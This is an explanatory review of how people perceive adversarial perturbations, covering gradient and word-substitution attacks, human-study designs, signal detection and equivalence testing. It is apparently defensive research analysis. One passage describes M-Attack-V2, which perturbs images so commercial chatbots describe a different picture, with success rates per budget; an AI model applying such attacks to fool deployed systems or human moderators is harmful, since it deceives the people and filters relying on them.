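# How adversarial perturbations change human perception of generated text and images

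## What is an adversarial perturbation, and how is its effect on people measured?

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image or text, computed or chosen to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The changed item is an adversarial example, and the item before the change is the original (many papers call it "clean"). The victim model is the one the attacker set out to fool. In the standard example, a faint pattern added to a photograph of a panda leads an image classifier to label it a gibbon. Similarly, swapping a few words in a film review may lead a text classifier to mistake a positive review for a negative one, or the reverse.

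Most research on adversarial perturbations studies how to fool machines and how to make them harder to fool. It assumes that a person would either not notice the perturbation or would still understand the altered text or image as before. Only experiments on people can test this assumption. Such experiments exist, but they ask different questions under different viewing conditions. A result such as "people caught 80% of the altered items" is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same people flagged unaltered items.

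### How attackers perturb images and text

A digital image is a grid of numbers. Each pixel in a colour picture has three of them (red, green and blue), and each runs from 0 to 255. During training, a model's developers measure its error with a loss function, which is high when the model's answer is wrong, and they adjust the model to bring the loss down. An attacker turns this around: the model stays fixed, and the image changes so that the loss goes up. The gradient of the loss tells the attacker, for every pixel value, whether to nudge it up or down. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made this into a one-step recipe, the fast gradient sign method:

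$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and J the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every pixel value with a non-zero slope moves by the same amount, ε. This amount is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker allows to any pixel value.

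Stronger attacks take many small steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat the multi-step version as the standard opponent for a defence to beat:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

L is again the loss, α is the step size, and Π is a projection. If a pixel value differs from its original value by more than ε, the projection moves it back to the nearest limit of the allowed range.

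Many papers rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1 and write the budget as a fraction. *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), for example, trains networks against budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. A budget of 8/255 allows each color value to change by up to eight steps on the 0–255 scale, about 3% of the full range, in either direction. A red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. A red value of 250 may end up only between 242 and 255, because attack software clips any value that would leave the scale, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes.

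Goodfellow and colleagues explained why 3% is enough using a simple model that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Shifting every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the total by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. The change to any one pixel stays at ε however large the picture is, while the effect on the total grows with n. A colour image 224 pixels square has 150,528 values, so the model adds up about 150,000 small changes in the same direction. Random noise of the same strength has far less effect because its changes mostly cancel out.

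*Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a software package for adversarial attacks, points out that a larger pixel limit makes the model more likely to err and the perturbation easier for a person to detect. Some attackers drop the limit altogether and, for example, recolour a wall or redraw the whole picture with a generative model. In these unrestricted attacks, the size of the pixel change does not guarantee anything about what people will see.

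Text is a different problem, because no word lies 3% of the way from "good" to "bad". The usual approach is a word-substitution attack, which replaces selected words with supposed synonyms. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced one called TextFooler, which needs no access to the inside of the victim model. It only sends in texts and reads off the predictions with their confidence scores. An invented example shows the steps. Suppose a model gives this restaurant review a 0.96 probability of being positive:

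> The soup was superb and the waiter friendly.

The attack first ranks the words by influence, deleting them one at a time and recording how far the score falls. Deleting "superb" lowers the score by 0.41, to 0.55, and deleting "friendly" lowers it by 0.16, to 0.80. Deleting "waiter" or "soup" barely changes it. The attack leaves function words such as "the" and "and" alone to preserve the grammar.

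Then it starts swapping from the top of the list. For "superb" it collects up to 50 near neighbours from a table of word similarities. It keeps those with the same part of speech and discards any that change the sentence too much according to a computed similarity score. Say "excellent" leaves the probability at 0.95 and "sumptuous" brings it to 0.62. Neither gets below 0.5, so the attack keeps the more damaging word and moves on to "friendly". With "amicable" in its place the score drops to 0.41, the model now calls the review negative, and the attack stops:

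> The soup was sumptuous and the waiter amicable.

Two of the eight words have changed. Anyone can still tell that the diner was happy, but it is less clear whether anyone would believe that a diner wrote it.

### The assumption about people, and an early test of it

In one of the founding papers, Goodfellow and colleagues described the pattern they added to a photograph as "imperceptibly small". Its budget was about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. But in the same paper they used a budget of 0.25 on handwritten digits, a quarter of the distance from black to white. They justified this by noting that people can read such images without difficulty. That may well be true, but a digit can be easy to read even when it has visibly been altered, and later work has tended to confuse being readable with being visibly unchanged. Mądry and colleagues were more careful. They said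 that they chose the allowed changes to capture perceptual similarity, and they named better notions of similarity as a direction for future research.

Changes to text cannot be strictly imperceptible, because two different strings of words are never indistinguishable, as Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) observed in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. Jin and colleagues still refer to "imperceptible alterations" in their abstract. In their human evaluation, they had two judges per task rate grammar, assign each text to a class and compare its meaning with the original's, but they did not ask the judges whether a text looked altered.

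Researchers disagree about whether an adversarial perturbation must be imperceptible by definition. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, deliberately leave this requirement out. They argue that if adversarial examples had to be imperceptible, none could fool people, because a person who changes their answer has perceived something. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, require imperceptibility for unrestricted attacks and say it must be tested on human raters. These positions are less opposed than they sound, because Elsayed's group wanted to know whether perturbations affect people, while Fazlija's group wanted to check attackers' claims that their changes are imperceptible.

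Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues tested people early on, in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015). They attacked a network that reads handwritten digits, using a method that limits how many pixels change but lets each one change a great deal. The method sets influential pixels to full intensity until the network reads the digit that the attacker wants. This worked 97.1% of the time and changed an average of 32 of the 784 pixels, or about 4%. The group then recruited 349 people through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and asked them whether each image showed a digit and, if so, which one.

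Participants recognised 97.4% of the unaltered images as digits and named 95.3% correctly. When the researchers changed less than about 14% of an image's pixels, participants recognised 95% as digits and named 90% correctly. When the researchers changed more than that, participants named 71% correctly. In a further round, the researchers varied how strongly they changed each pixel, and at moderate strengths people did about as well as on the unaltered images.

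The study did show that the digits mostly stayed readable, and its sample was large for its time. But the error rate roughly doubled, from 4.7% to 10%, as accuracy fell from 95.3% to 90%. More seriously, Papernot and colleagues concluded that people "cannot perceive" the perturbation without asking the participants whether they could see it. A person can read a 7 on speckled paper and still see the speckles. Thirty-two pixels at full intensity on a plain background would probably be hard to miss, though the study has no data on this.

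Human evaluations in the text literature were mostly far smaller. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) tabulated the human evaluation in fifteen papers that each proposed an attack. Three had none, two did not report the number of participants, nine used between two and twenty people, and one used 297.

### Five questions that a study can ask

A researcher could show people the soup review to answer any of five questions, and would learn little about the other four from answering one.

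One question is whether readers notice the changes. Suspicion is a person's judgement, on seeing an item without its original, that someone has altered it or that a machine wrote it. This depends on the setting. Morris and colleagues remark that a sentence which passes in a young child's homework might stand out in an academic paper. Detectability is how well people can point to the parts that changed, here "sumptuous" and "amicable". Attackers often claim imperceptibility, which needs a definition that allows the claim to be tested. An attack is imperceptible if people judge the altered items as they judge originals, within a margin stated in advance.

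Another question is whether people still give the changed item the same label or meaning as the original, a property called validity. Validity is often essential to an attacker, because getting a hateful message past a filter achieves nothing if people no longer read it as hateful. Whether people notice a change is separate from whether it alters the meaning, as Morris and colleagues illustrate with a line of Shakespeare. "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" is good English but reverses the meaning. "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" keeps the meaning, but the change is easy to notice because nobody in Shakespeare's time wrote "gonna".

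Another measure is coherence and plausibility, meaning whether the text is grammatical and clear, or whether the picture shows a scene that could exist. Because people also make grammar mistakes, Dyrmishi and colleagues separate the errors present in an altered text from those the attack introduced, and only the introduced errors can fairly be blamed on the attack.

Usefulness concerns whether a reader or viewer can still use the item for its purpose, such as getting correct facts or enjoying a picture. After a word swap, an encyclopaedia entry could still read smoothly and stay on topic but give the wrong date. Researchers on text attacks seem to ask about usefulness least, and the table by Dyrmishi and colleagues has no column for it.

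The last question is whether the perturbation biases judgement. People who see the altered picture may lean towards the answer the attacker wanted the machine to give, without knowing why. Testing whether people notice the perturbation cannot detect this bias, which a visible change could also cause. Elsayed and colleagues deliberately used perturbations that participants could see, with a budget of 32 on the 0–255 scale, and tested whether these changes swayed a quick decision.

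Which question matters depends on the attacker's goal. A phishing email has to look as if a person wrote it, but someone who disguises a pirated PDF to get it past a copyright filter doesn't need to hide the changes from the people who download it, since they know about the tampering and don't mind.

### Study designs and their chance levels

Every design has a score that a person would reach by guessing, and results only mean something in relation to it.

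| Design | Example of the task | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Single item, two answers | Did a human write this text, or did a computer alter it? | 50% correct, if half the items are altered |
| Side-by-side pair | Which of these two images is the modified one? | 50% correct |
| Pointing | Select the n altered words in a text of N words | n/N of the altered words |
| Naming the content | Which digit is this? | 10% correct with ten digits |
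| Forced choice, right answer on offer | Cat or dog? (the picture shows a cat) | 50% correct |
| Forced choice, both answers wrong | Cat or dog? (the picture shows an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog") | 50% choose the attacker's target |
| Rating scale | From "definitely modified" (−2) to "definitely real" (+2) | None; the comparison is with ratings of originals |

Showing a single item is the most realistic design, because a moderator or a newspaper reader almost never has the original to compare. A pair is easier for the viewer, and easiest when it holds two versions of the same picture, since the attacker made every difference between them. Dyrmishi and colleagues used both designs and sensibly left the pairs until last. Each participant first judged ten texts one at a time, five altered and five original, and never saw two versions of the same text in this part. Participants then saw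 four new altered texts, were told how many words had been changed, and had to pick out exactly that many. Finally, they saw the originals alongside the altered texts and answered questions about meaning and introduced errors.

Fazlija and colleagues screen participants with six pairs of images, each containing one modified image and one unmodified image of something else, and admit those who get at least five right. Someone guessing at random would pass 7 times in 64, or about 11% of the time. That is tolerable for a first filter, and the framework adds attention checks later.

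In the main task of that framework, each person rates 50 real and 50 modified images, one at a time, on the five-point scale. The researchers prefer the scale to a forced yes or no because it distinguishes mild suspicion from certainty. But the ratings have no natural zero, so an average of +0.3 for modified images means little without the average for real ones. To claim that people cannot tell the two apart, researchers must run a test showing that the averages lie within a set margin of each other.

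The wording of the question matters about as much as the study design. Morris and colleagues object to the common practice of asking whether two texts are "similar", because people may call two sentences similar even when a one-word difference reverses the meaning. They instead ask people to rate whether the change preserves the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and propose an average of 4 as the pass mark.

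Experimenters must also choose how long people see each image. With unlimited time, most people name the animal in an ordinary photograph correctly, so a small effect would not show up in their answers. Elsayed and colleagues flashed each picture for 63 milliseconds and followed it with ten high-contrast random patterns of 20 milliseconds each, which cut short any further processing. Under those conditions people make mistakes even on the original images, and a slight bias toward one answer can change the score. Brief viewing also makes human vision more like the victim model, which processes an image in a single forward pass. Results obtained this way apply to a first glance and do not show what a moderator would conclude after five seconds.

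The aeroplane task in the table, from the same experiment, tests whether perturbations do more than make pictures harder to see. If people were merely less accurate on perturbed pictures, poorer visibility could be the explanation. In this task, people see an aeroplane but can choose only "cat" or "dog", so both answers are wrong. Loss of quality alone would give them no reason to prefer one over the other, so a lean towards the attacker's target must have some other cause.

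### Hits, false alarms and d′

In nearly all studies of whether people notice perturbations, the participants know that some items have been altered. Dyrmishi and colleagues open their questionnaire by explaining what computer-altered text is, and Fazlija and colleagues describe common ways of modifying an image. Such explanations are hard to avoid, but they make participants suspicious of unaltered items too. Measuring detection therefore requires both a hit rate and a false alarm rate. The hit rate is the share of altered items that an observer calls altered, and the false alarm rate is the share of unaltered items that the observer calls altered.

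Signal detection theory, which psychologists use for judgements of this kind, gives a way to combine them. It supposes that every item strikes the observer as more or less strange. Originals vary in strangeness, altered items vary too but are stranger on average, and the observer says "altered" whenever the strangeness passes some private threshold. A jumpy observer sets the threshold low and collects more hits and more false alarms together. The sensitivity index d′ (pronounced "dee-prime") separates the ability to tell items apart from the jumpiness:

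$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.1) is −1.28. If strangeness follows a normal curve of the same width for altered and original items, d′ is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 means that the observer cannot tell the two kinds of item apart.

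Two hypothetical observers each look at 100 altered images and 100 originals. Each correctly identifies 80 of the altered images, but the first also mistakes 50 originals for altered images, while the second mistakes 10.

| | First observer | Second observer |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 80% |
| False alarm rate | 50% | 10% |
| d′ | 0.84 − 0 = 0.84 | 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12 |
| Correct answers overall | 65% | 85% |
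| Share of "altered" verdicts that are right | 80 of 130 (62%) | 80 of 90 (89%) |

Judged by hit rate alone, these two people would look equally good. A third person, who called 80% of both the altered items and the originals "altered", would also look better than their d′ of 0 shows.

This problem arises in practice because some of the measures in use are hit rates. Dyrmishi and colleagues define suspiciousness as the percentage of altered texts that people recognise as computer-altered, which is hard to interpret without the percentage of original texts that people also call altered. Morris and colleagues propose to count an altered text as unsuspicious if no more than a set share of judges call it altered. That rule also ignores how judges rate originals, so a panel that rarely suspects alteration would pass almost any text. The test they actually ran is sounder, because they showed judges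 a shuffled mix of real and altered film-review sentences and reported overall accuracy, which was 69.2% against a chance level of 50%. That corresponds to a d′ of about 1 if the judges mistook real sentences for altered ones as often as the reverse, but the accuracy figure alone does not show whether they did.

The index d′ also helps compare results across experimental designs, where raw percentages mislead. An observer with a d′ of 1 and no bias toward either answer gets about 69% right when judging single items. Given pairs, each with one original and one altered item drawn at random, the same observer would get about 76% right without being any more sensitive to the alteration.

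## Do people notice adversarial changes to images?

Whether people notice adversarial changes to images depends on the attack and, to a surprising extent, on how researchers ask. Fazlija and colleagues had 346 people rate images from six unrestricted attacks. For every attack, people rated the altered images as far more likely to be modified than ordinary photographs. Researchers who test their own attacks, usually on fewer people, tend to report that most of their altered images go unnoticed. False alarms explain part of this conflict, and the victim models that the attacks had to fool probably explain another part.

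### Six unrestricted attacks and 346 raters

Three of the six attacks change colours. SemanticAdv shifts the hue and saturation of the whole picture without changing its brightness, and tries up to 1,000 shifts. cAdv recolours regions by giving colour hints to an existing colourisation model. Natural Color Fool (NCF) splits the picture into segments and recolours them from a library of realistic colours. The other three attacks use diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators. DiffAttack adjusts a diffusion model's internal representation of the picture while trying to preserve its layout. AdvPP generates new versions of the picture that stay close to its meaning and also tend to fool the victim model. ACA searches among the pictures that a diffusion model can produce near the original, and often produces a new image that only loosely resembles the original.

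All six attacks had to fool the same model, a ResNet-50 image classifier trained on adversarial examples to resist pixel changes of up to 4/255. Faint noise rarely fools such a model, so the attacks had to make larger changes.

The photographs came from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled pictures. The researchers kept 2,966 that the victim model classified correctly with high confidence, that showed a single recognisable object, and that had no watermarks, borders or filters. The last condition matters for measuring false alarms, because someone who says a watermarked photograph has been modified is partly right.

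The researchers ran a separate experiment for each attack, with separate participants recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Colour-blind participants would miss many of the changes, so the researchers invited only people who had said they were not colour-blind. They then tested everyone's colour vision with four plates that hide a digit among coloured dots and one plate with no digit, and excluded anyone who made a mistake. Participants next took the comprehension check with six image pairs. The main task included six attention checks. Three were photographs so badly corrupted that the modification was obvious, and three were pictures with a written instruction to give a particular answer. The researchers also excluded anyone who failed two of these checks.

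The researchers invited 128 people to the SemanticAdv experiment. Seventeen failed the colour test, 16 failed the comprehension check, 5 failed the attention checks, and another 16 left early or had technical problems, which left 74. Many people who failed the colour test never chose the answer "I don't see a digit", so the researchers suspect that some were careless rather than colour-blind. The experiments on cAdv and NCF ended up with 61 people each, and those on the diffusion attacks with 50 each.

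The comprehension check selects for people who are good at detecting changes, because participants have to spot modified images to get in. In the cAdv experiment, the researchers added back seven people who had got only four of the six pairs right, and the gap between the ratings of real and altered images shrank from 2.59 to 2.54 points. The check therefore hardly matters for a conspicuous attack, though it might matter more for a subtle one.

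The instructions listed unnatural colours, noise and oddly sharp edges as modifications, and warned that genuine photographs from the early 2000s can look low-quality. People spent an average of six to eight seconds on each image, much longer than most pictures get on a social media feed.

The ratings run from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The gaps in the last column come from the unrounded ratings.

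| Attack | Share of attempts that fooled the victim model | Mean rating of real images | Mean rating of altered images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | 14% | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 31% | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 92% | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 45% | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 8% | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 43% | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 |

The researchers had decided to treat a gap of up to 0.2 as negligible. The gaps in the table range from more than five to almost fourteen times that size.

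The attacks leave different traces. NCF often fills the picture with strong, implausible colour, while cAdv leaves distinct coloured patches and SemanticAdv a greyish tint. DiffAttack tends to smooth textures until they look unreal, and it garbles any writing in the picture. AdvPP more subtly sharpens edges and bends things in the background. ACA makes the main object somewhat abstract and loses background detail.

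The real photographs came from the same pool in every experiment, but people rated them at 0.92 or higher in four experiments and at only 0.59 in the one on AdvPP and 0.72 in the one on ACA. People in these two experiments also took about 23 minutes, against 18 or 19 in the others. They seem to look longer and start to doubt ordinary photographs when alterations are harder to spot. The gap between the ratings of real and altered images adjusts for this doubt. SemanticAdv looks slightly less visible than ACA when judged only by the ratings of altered images, but ACA does slightly better when judged by the gap.

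Fazlija and colleagues later ran a seventh study with 50 more people. It tested GA-DMI-FSA, an attack that does not use the victim model but searches for the smallest change that fools a set of other models. People rated its images at −0.52 and the real ones at 0.49, a gap of 1.01. But only 108 of its 2,966 images fooled the victim model.

The results suggest a trade-off between fooling the robust model and going unnoticed, although seven attacks are too few to settle this. Ranking the attacks by success rate and by gap gives a rank correlation of about 0.8. NCF fooled the model most often and was the most visible, while the two least visible attacks almost never worked. The researchers instead conclude that an attack's success against the model does not correlate with its imperceptibility.

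### Testing a claim that people see no difference

The usual significance test cannot show that an attack is imperceptible. It assumes there is no difference between altered and real images, and rejects that assumption only if the data would be surprising under it. A researcher who shows a few images to five people will probably find no significant difference even if the changes are visible, because five people give such a noisy estimate.

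Fazlija and colleagues use the two one-sided tests (TOST) procedure, which reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the difference is too large unless the data show otherwise.

1. The researchers choose a margin, here 0.2 points in either direction.
2. They estimate the gap D, the mean rating of real images minus the mean rating of altered ones, along with its standard error SE, which measures how much D would vary from sample to sample. Since each participant saw a different random selection of images, they estimate both with a statistical model that allows for lenient and harsh raters and for odd-looking photographs.
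3. They assume that real images score higher by at least 0.2, and test whether the observed gap is too small to fit that assumption.
4. They assume that altered images score higher by at least 0.2, and test that as well. This could happen if, for instance, an attack cleaned up the flaws of an old photograph.
5. They declare the images equivalent only if the data reject both assumptions.

With large samples and the usual 5% threshold, the two tests come down to these conditions:

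$$\frac{D - 0.2}{SE} < -1.645 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{D + 0.2}{SE} > 1.645$$

This is the same as asking whether the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies wholly between −0.2 and 0.2. Some invented results show how this test and the ordinary one can come apart:

| Gap D | SE | 90% interval | Ordinary test | TOST | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.28 to 0.38 | Not significant | Fails | Nothing; the study is too small |
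| 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.03 to 0.13 | Not significant | Passes | Any difference is within the margin |
| 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.05 to 0.19 | Significant | Passes | People respond to the change, but only slightly |
| 1.11 | 0.10 | 0.95 to 1.27 | Significant | Fails | People see a clear difference |

A study can fail TOST because the change is obvious or because the estimate is imprecise, as the invented gaps of 1.11 and 0.05 show. A failed test alone therefore does not prove that people can see the change. Fazlija and colleagues are too quick to treat the failures themselves as an indication that the gaps exceed the margin.

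Their conclusion is still correct. For all six attacks, the p-value for the assumption that real images score at least 0.2 higher was 1.000. In a one-sided test, the p-value for the opposite assumption is one minus this value, so the data reject gaps of 0.2 or less with a p-value below 0.001. For the seventh attack, the same calculation gives about 0.0002. The studies were therefore large enough to show that these attacks are visible.

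The researchers set the margin of 0.2 by drawing 50 million random groups of 50 participants from each of the first three experiments. The average rating of real photographs varied most in the SemanticAdv experiment, where it ranged from 0.75 to 1.11, or up to about 0.2 either side of the overall mean. The margin therefore reflects how much ratings of unaltered photographs vary with the choice of raters, not the smallest change that would matter to a moderator or a newspaper reader.

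The 0.2-point margin is also quite strict. Ratings across the six experiments had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, so a gap of 0.2 points corresponds to a d′ of roughly 0.16. An unbiased observer with that sensitivity would classify about 53% of single images correctly, compared with 50% by guessing. A looser margin would be reasonable, but none of the seven attacks would have passed even with a margin of 0.9.

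### Faint noise under a pixel budget

Attacks with a small pixel budget should be harder to see. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this for M-Attack-V2, an attack on commercial chatbots that accept images. The attack adds noise to one picture until several public image encoders, which turn pictures into lists of numbers, give it similar numbers to those of a quite different target picture. The chatbot then often describes the target as well.

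Participants saw 50 images in random order, 25 of them altered, and labelled each one "perturbed" or "clean". They correctly labelled 42% of the altered images at a perturbation budget of 16 on the 0–255 scale, and 27.4% at a budget of 8. The researchers stress that participants missed 58% of the altered images at the larger budget even though they knew they were looking for perturbations.

The same study's results for clean images make the attacker's apparent success less clear. People correctly labelled 98% of clean images at the larger budget and 93.1% at the smaller one, so the false alarm rates were 2% and 6.9%.

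| | Budget 16 | Budget 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Altered images called "perturbed" | 42% | 27.4% |
| Clean images called "perturbed" | 2% | 6.9% |
| d′ | −0.20 − (−2.05) = 1.85 | −0.60 − (−1.48) = 0.88 |
| Share of "perturbed" verdicts that are right | 95% | 80% |
| Accuracy of an unbiased observer with this d′ | 82% | 67% |

At the larger perturbation budget, people could tell the images apart fairly well, but they were very reluctant to say "perturbed". When they did say it, they were nearly always right. People equally able to tell the images apart but slightly more willing to say "perturbed" would have caught many more of the perturbed images. At the smaller budget, the images were harder to tell apart, and d′ fell by half.

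These values of d′ are rough because they are sensitive to the false alarm rate, and the reported 2% of 25 clean images is only half an image per person. If the rate were 4%, d′ would be 1.55. Zhao and colleagues report averages over "10 user groups" but don't give the number of people in a group, so we can't tell how precise the percentages are.

For unrestricted attacks, Fazlija and colleagues found a mean rating of 0.87 for real images and −1.26 for altered ones across all six experiments. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation of about 1.2 gives roughly 1.7, close to the d′ of 1.85 for noise at a budget of 16. The 1.7 isn't strictly a d′, because ratings pile up at the ends of a five-point scale and the average mixes very different attacks. Still, participants in the two studies may have been about equally good at the task, even though one group reported that its images mostly pass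 a human check and the other that people can easily tell altered images from real ones.

In a second test by Zhao and colleagues, ten participants saw 40 images, were told that exactly half were perturbed, and had to select the 20 that looked most perturbed. This fixed the overall selection rate at 50%, whatever participants noticed. In fact, all 40 images were perturbed, ten by each of four attacks, with a budget of 16. Participants selected 84% of the images from an attack called AnyAttack, 54% from SSA-CWA, 30% from the original M-Attack and 32% from M-Attack-V2.

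These percentages average exactly 50% because people picked 20 altered images out of 40. The average would have been the same if all four attacks had been obvious, or all four invisible, so the test only ranks the attacks against each other. AnyAttack is the easiest to see, and the two versions of M-Attack look about equally subtle. The test does not show that people would notice only 32% of M-Attack-V2's images, since that figure would rise if AnyAttack were replaced with a fainter attack, even if M-Attack-V2's images stayed the same.

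Shrinking the budget makes the noise harder to see but makes the attack succeed less often. Against GPT-6 Astra, a commercial model, M-Attack-V2 succeeded with 68% of images at a budget of 16, 44% at 8 and 13% at 4. The researchers did not test people on images at a budget of 4.

### Hiding the change where people look less closely

A pixel budget applies equally to all parts of a picture, but people notice a speck on a plain wall much sooner than the same speck on gravel. Göpfert and colleagues (2020) built on this in *Adversarial Attacks Hidden in Plain Sight*, testing whether people notice noise confined to certain parts of the image.

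Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, apply the idea to adversarial patches. A patch attack changes only one region, but it can change that region as much as it likes. Earlier patches often looked like garish stickers. The new method first looks for a good place to put the patch. For every possible position (i, j) it computes a score:

$$G(i,j) = \sum_{k,l} \frac{J(i+k,\, j+l)}{\text{Sens}(i+k,\, j+l)}$$

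The sum runs over all pixels in the patch. J is high where the victim model relies on the image for its decision, and Sens is high where people would easily notice a change. The method estimates Sens from the contrast between neighbouring pixels, so Sens is high in smooth areas and low in busy textures. The best position is therefore one that the model relies on and that has enough texture to hide the change.

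The method then alters the patch step by step, with a penalty on changes in places where people are sensitive to them. Each step scales a pixel's red, green and blue values by the same factor, which makes the pixel lighter or darker but keeps its hue. It stops once the model is 90% confident in the attacker's label or after 1,000 steps. In the main experiments, the patch was 84 by 84 pixels and covered 14% of a 224 by 224 image.

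For the user study, Dutta and Zhang recruited 28 people with a background in machine learning, 82% of whom knew about adversarial examples. Each person saw 20 pairs of images, one clean and one adversarial. Ten pairs contained the new patch, and ten contained a patch from an ordinary multi-step attack with a budget of 16/255. Participants could answer that the left image, the right image, both, or neither looked adversarial. They picked out 4.2% of the new patches and 94.5% of the ordinary ones.

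The large difference between the two attacks is hard to dismiss, because the same people did the same task for both. It also shows that a pixel budget may be a poor guide to visibility. People nearly always found the patch with a strict limit on every pixel and nearly always missed the one with no limit.

The 4.2% is less informative as an absolute number. Someone who sees no difference, or has a faint hunch but doesn't trust it, can answer "both look clean" and score zero instead of the 50% expected from guessing. Psychologists have long known that people often beat chance on a forced choice while insisting they are guessing. A test of whether the new patch leaves any visible trace would have to drop the "both clean" option, or at least compare how often people picked the adversarial image with how often they wrongly picked the clean one. The ordinary patches in the same session probably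 also made people less likely to report the new one, because a subtle patch looks clean compared with one that nearly everyone spots.

In practice this matters less than it might seem, because a moderator with only a faint hunch will usually let the image through. Showing images in pairs also makes the patches easier to spot than they would be in a single image. If machine-learning specialists miss almost all of them even then, casual viewers are unlikely to find them. However, the result holds for small images and ordinary victim models. Fooling a model with the kind of robust training that Fazlija's group used might require a more visible patch.

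### Why DiffAttack looked so obvious

The paper that introduced DiffAttack has "imperceptible" in its title, but the attack's images had a gap of 2.39 points in the ratings, the third largest of the six. The most likely explanation is the victim model, a robust ResNet-50. Fazlija and colleagues fooled it with 45.2% of images using DiffAttack's default settings. In *Latent Transfer Attack*, Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) ran DiffAttack with its recommended settings against an ordinary ResNet-50 and fooled it with 92.7%. The image sets differ somewhat, but both come from ImageNet.

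Most faint patterns have little effect on a robust model, so the attack has to alter features that affect it more, such as edges and textures, which people also use. There is also a selection effect, because participants rated only images that had fooled the robust model, and the attack may well have changed these most.

Fazlija and colleagues argue that their findings do not depend on the victim model. They counted how many of four ordinary models each of their existing images fooled, and found almost no correlation between that count and how real the image looked to people. For DiffAttack the correlation was −0.16, meaning that images that fooled more models looked slightly less real. But every one of those images came from an attack on the robust model, so the check can't show how DiffAttack's images would have looked if the victim had been an ordinary model, as its developers intended.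 Testing that would take new images and new raters, and the researchers estimate that the ratings alone would cost about $293 per attack.

The colour attacks also looked worse in this study than in the original papers. The researchers suggest that those papers may have shown a flattering selection of examples. Attack papers usually show readers a handful of pictures, while participants in this study saw a random selection.

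Shaar and colleagues also propose their own attack, which changes the compressed representation that an image generator, Stable Diffusion, uses for a picture and then decodes the result. The changes are smooth and spread over larger areas, whereas ordinary adversarial noise is fine-grained. The attack has a budget of 16/255 but enforces it only with a penalty, so some pixels can exceed it. Shaar and colleagues describe the changes as spatially coherent, but that does not necessarily make them less visible. Human vision is less sensitive to very fine grain than to somewhat coarser patterns, so a soft blotch on a clear sky can stand out more than fine noise of the same strength.

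### Which design choices drive the results

| Study and attack | Limit on the change | Task | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fazlija and colleagues, six attacks | None on pixels | Rate single images from −2 to +2 | 346 | Gaps of 1.11 to 2.72 between real and altered |
| Fazlija and colleagues, GA-DMI-FSA | None on pixels | The same | 50 | Gap of 1.01 |
| Zhao and colleagues, M-Attack-V2 | 16/255 | Call single images "perturbed" or "clean" | 10 groups of unstated size | 42% caught, 2% false alarms |
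| Zhao and colleagues, M-Attack-V2 | 8/255 | The same | 10 groups of unstated size | 27.4% caught, 6.9% false alarms |
| Zhao and colleagues, four attacks | 16/255 | Pick the 20 most perturbed of 40 altered images | 10 | 30% to 84% picked; a ranking only |
| Dutta and Zhang, new patch | None inside the patch | Pairs, with "both look clean" allowed | 28 | 4.2% found |
| Dutta and Zhang, ordinary patch | 16/255 inside the patch | The same | 28 | 94.5% found |

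The table lists detection rates of 42% and 94.5% for the same budget, 16/255. Some of that difference must come from the task, since pairs are easier to judge than single images. Some probably comes from the noise. A square of noise has a border where it meets untouched pixels, while noise over a whole picture can look like the result of a poor camera or heavy compression. The two studies differed in both the task and the noise, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

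The answer format matters most for the raw percentages. Zhao's participants had to answer "perturbed" or "clean", and they set a very high threshold for answering "perturbed". A rating scale would also have recorded milder suspicions, which is one reason altered images look so visible in Fazlija's ratings.

The other images in a session also affect people's judgments. The same pool of real photographs scored up to half a point lower when shown among subtler alterations, and a faint patch may seem clean after an obvious one. Comparing detection rates across papers is therefore risky, even when the budget and task are the same.

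None of these studies ran an equivalence test on faint noise, but their figures allow a rough guess at the result. M-Attack-V2 at a budget of 8 had a d′ of 0.88, which would correspond to a gap of about 1.1 points if the ratings were spread as widely as in Fazlija's data. That is about the same as the gap for AdvPP and more than five times the equivalence margin.

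## Can a barely visible perturbation bias what people see?

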